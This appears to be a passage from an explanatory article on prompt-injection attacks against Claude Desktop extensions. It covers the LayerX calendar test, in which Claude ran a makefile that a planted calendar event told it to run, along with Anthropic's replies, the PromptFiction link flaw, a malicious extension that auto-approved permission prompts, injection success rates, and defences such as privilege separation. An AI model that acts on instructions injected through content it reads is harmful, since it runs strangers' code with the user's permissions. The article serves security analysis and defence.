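Anthropic's fix stopped a web address from ending an AppleScript string early, but the extensions still run with the permissions of the user's account. Claude also still reads text written by strangers, then decides which tool to call and what arguments to pass. In February 2026, another security company showed that an attacker could exploit this arrangement without any coding flaw, and Anthropic declined to change it.

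### Why prompt injection has no equivalent of escaping

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the standard fix for older kinds of injection does not work for language models.

SQL injection is the database version of command injection. A website pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the text changes what the query does. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the query and the text to the database separately, so the database never reads the text as an instruction. Passing a web address to AppleScript through `argv` works the same way.

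A language model has no second channel of this kind. It receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the web page as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what should come next. Developers can put markers around the web page and train the model to distrust instructions inside them. David C considers both techniques helpful, but the training only makes the model more likely to respect the markers.

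Filtering the text doesn't solve the problem either. Koi's attack needed a quotation mark, which a program can find and escape, but "install this program" is made of ordinary words that an attacker can rephrase endlessly. A filter can't remove every instruction, because people often want Claude to follow some of them, such as the steps in an installation guide. Whether Claude should follow an instruction depends on what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the instruction alone.

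David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The practical advice is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can then do.

### The calendar test

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test with a Google Calendar event called "Task Management". The event contained plain-English instructions to download code from a public repository into a specified folder and then run its makefile, a file of commands for building a program.

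The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event through its calendar connector and carried out both of the event's instructions through Desktop Commander, a separate extension that runs commands on the user's computer. Both connectors worked as intended. AppleScript was not involved, because the folder was on a Windows drive.

This attack is easier than Koi's because Claude only had to understand the instructions and write suitable commands itself, whereas it had to copy Koi's malicious address exactly. It is harder because the victim needs a tool that runs commands, and the security vendor Geordie AI pointed out that Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed. Koi's victims needed only an extension that appeared to open web pages.

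People write tasks for themselves in their calendars, and a programmer could well have written this one, but Claude wrongly assumed that the event expressed the user's wishes. LayerX stresses that it used no hidden text or clever wording, which makes the result more worrying because the attacker needed no skill. But the user's vague request had invited Claude to act on whatever the calendar held, so the test is weak evidence about how Claude treats instructions that go against the user's request.

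LayerX reported that more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions were affected, but did not explain how it counted either. Koi counted far more downloads for just three extensions, so the 10,000 presumably covers a narrower group. Neither figure measures how many people were at risk, which required connecting Claude both to a source of strangers' text and to a tool that runs commands, and letting that tool run without asking. LayerX also wrote that the attack works "reliably", but did not say how many times it tested the attack or on which version of Claude.

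The company rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, a score that its principal security researcher, Roy Paz, chose himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. BeyondMachines noted that the flaw has no CVE number. The score looks slightly too high. Under CVSS 3.0, one of the two versions Paz used, an attack can score 10 only if the victim does not have to do anything, and here the victim has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. Correcting the user-interaction rating lowers the score to 9.6, which is still critical. The label "zero-click" is also imprecise, because the attack depends on the victim's request.

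### What the two companies argued

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied to LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is the set of attacks a company designs its product to withstand. Anthropic described Claude Desktop's support for MCP as a local development tool. Users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them, and the servers can reach only what those permissions allow. On this view, the user's settings and the computer's existing protections form the security boundary.

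Jennifer Martinez, an Anthropic spokesperson, made the argument most fully in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). She said that the attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", and that users should be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. She added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that Anthropic was working on the problem along with the rest of the industry.

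LayerX blames the way Claude combines connectors. It argues that calendar data should reach a tool that runs commands only with "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once", and that Claude has no fixed safeguard to enforce this. Until Anthropic adds one, LayerX advises people not to use MCP connectors on any computer where security matters. Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies encourage users to give their tools deep access to sensitive data but do not see themselves as responsible when an attacker exploits that access.

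Both companies accept that the user should consent, but they disagree about what the user consents to. Someone who tells Claude Desktop to always allow Desktop Commander has approved every future command, whatever led Claude to write it, and Anthropic treats that as enough. LayerX wants the user to approve passing calendar data to the tool, because a permission for the whole tool covers commands that came from a stranger's invitation as well as those the user asked for.

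The test probably depended on such a permission. LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared, but does not describe its approval settings. Paz told CSO Online that Claude "may" pass data between tools without consulting the user. Martinez's account fits better with the protocol's guide, in which Claude asks before each operation, and with the button that lets users turn those prompts off. If the testers had pressed that button, their configuration caused the missing prompt, and LayerX should have said so.

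A person who installs a tool for running any command, and then turns off its prompts, has accepted that Claude may sometimes run the wrong one. They are much less likely to foresee that anyone who can get an event into their calendar could choose the command. The danger comes from combining two connectors that each look reasonable alone, and ten connectors make 45 pairs. Martinez's comparison with third-party software fails here because an ordinary command-line program does not read its owner's calendar and act on it.

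The phrase "local development tool" also fits badly with how Anthropic promoted extensions in 2025, when it told users they would not have to vet code. In a separate advisory, Geordie AI warned that one-click installation lets extensions accumulate without a security review, and that a directory listing may make people think someone has vetted them.

Paz also told CSO Online that Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, unlike Claude, ask before they go beyond the user's explicit instruction. Asking first would be an advantage, but the comparison is uneven. Paz's colleague Eyal Arazi explained that most rival agents work inside a browser, whose sandbox keeps them away from the user's files. A fairer test would have connected the same calendar and command-running server to another desktop application.

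Outside experts disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, told CSO Online that chaining actions together is the purpose of an agent, so companies should control which extensions their staff can use. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, rejected this defence because Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, and then released desktop extensions without one. Lambros has the better argument, because an agent can be free to combine tools and still be required to stop before it runs a stranger's program.

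### Which flaws Anthropic repaired

Anthropic did fix a different way of attacking Claude Desktop a few months later. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026), a report for Oasis Security, described a flaw in how the application handled links. One click on a specially made link could submit a prompt before the user could read it. On a standard installation, the prompt could tell Claude to gather the user's past conversations and send them out. If Claude could also work with files, an attacker might be able to run code.

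Anthropic fixed this in version 1.1.2321, and a prompt that arrives through a link is now sent only when the user presses send. Claude Desktop was past that version by May 2026, so people who kept it up to date had the fix well before Oasis published in July.

Anthropic's decisions fit a fairly simple rule. In the cases it repaired, software did something it was not meant to do. Control Chrome's tool for opening web pages ran shell commands, the Git server ignored the folder the user had set, and Claude Desktop sent a message the user had not sent. Engineers could correct each of these with a fixed check. In the calendar test, every program worked as designed, and the error lay in Claude's judgement about whose instructions to follow. There was no faulty code to correct, so a remedy would have needed a new restriction on what Claude may do with what it reads.

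Anthropic responded the same way when OX Security, another security company, reported that MCP itself allowed attackers to run code on vulnerable systems. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

This is a workable way to sort bug reports but a poor guide to danger, because an attacker's program can do just as much harm when a design decision lets it in. Anthropic has not applied it strictly, either. Weizman's report *ThisBash Escape*, published by Forever Security in November 2026, showed that a malicious browser extension could run commands on a computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude Desktop from another device. Anthropic accepted the flaw as valid and chose to retire Dispatch, but Weizman says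 the same design remains in Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

The dispute would matter much less if Claude ignored every malicious instruction. Anthropic publishes test results on this in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a card released on 5 February 2026, four days before LayerX's report. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures for two later models.

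| Model | Test conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer through its screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
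| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but most persistent attackers succeeded against it in another, so the setting matters a great deal. Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it is not a guarantee. If each scenario counts as one trial and the scenarios fairly represent real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers can also study a model and design new attacks for it.

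Later models have mostly continued the improvement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in material the model reads. If that is the Gray Swan test in an unchanged form, the attack success rate must have been below 2.0%. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 as well. However, an analysis from the Norwegian research institute Simula found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection.

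Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies these as instructions in text that users paste in themselves, such as an email they want help with.

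None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They also don't show how a current model would handle the calendar event. The September robustness tests covered coding, computer use and browsing. A model that ignores hidden text on a web page might still run the makefile, because the user in the calendar case had asked it to act on what it found.

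### What each control stops

An organisation's allowlist, the list of extensions its members may use, takes effect before an attack begins. Anthropic also lets companies override the list with a policy set on each computer. A company that blocks Desktop Commander and similar tools prevents the calendar attack. But companies approve extensions one at a time, while the risk depends on the combination. An allowlist would also have done little to stop PromptJacking, because Anthropic wrote the affected extensions and many companies would have approved them among the first.

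The user approves each call after Claude has chosen a tool and before the server runs it. This should work better against the calendar attack than against Koi's. Someone who asked about their calendar and sees a request to download and build a program has an obvious reason to refuse, while Koi's malicious address began like the link the user expected. Approval does nothing for people who have switched it off, and those who approve dozens of calls a day may stop reading the requests. It also works only if a person presses the button, and in Weizman's demonstration the malicious browser extension clicked "Allow" automatically.

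A sandbox limits the damage once a command is running. It could keep the attacker's program away from SSH keys or prevent it from contacting the attacker's server, and would have helped against both attacks. Desktop Commander is harder to confine than Control Chrome because people install it to work on their own files, and an attacker can also reach whatever the sandbox leaves open for the user. A sandbox also can't prevent the misuse of a power a tool is supposed to have, such as sending a text message in the user's name.

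Separating tools that read strangers' text from tools that run commands stops the attack after Claude reads the malicious text but before it can run a command. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who sends a calendar invitation has no right to run programs on the recipient's computer, so Claude would lose access to Desktop Commander once it had read the event. Claude Desktop could enforce this rule in ordinary code, so it would hold even if the model were completely fooled.

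It would also stop Claude from reading about a software error on the web and then testing a repair on the user's computer in the same conversation, which is the kind of work people install these tools for. A milder version would bring back the approval prompt whenever outside text had entered the conversation, even for tools the user had chosen to always allow. That would add the user consent LayerX asked for and leave most of Anthropic's design unchanged.

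David C also points to a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which a model plans its steps from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. A calendar event could then supply a date or a name but could not add a step. The design handles requests like "take care of it" badly, because Claude can't plan the work until it has read the events.

Any such separation also depends on knowing which tools can run commands. Before the August 2025 fix, `open_url` could run them, but a careful administrator would have classed it as harmless.
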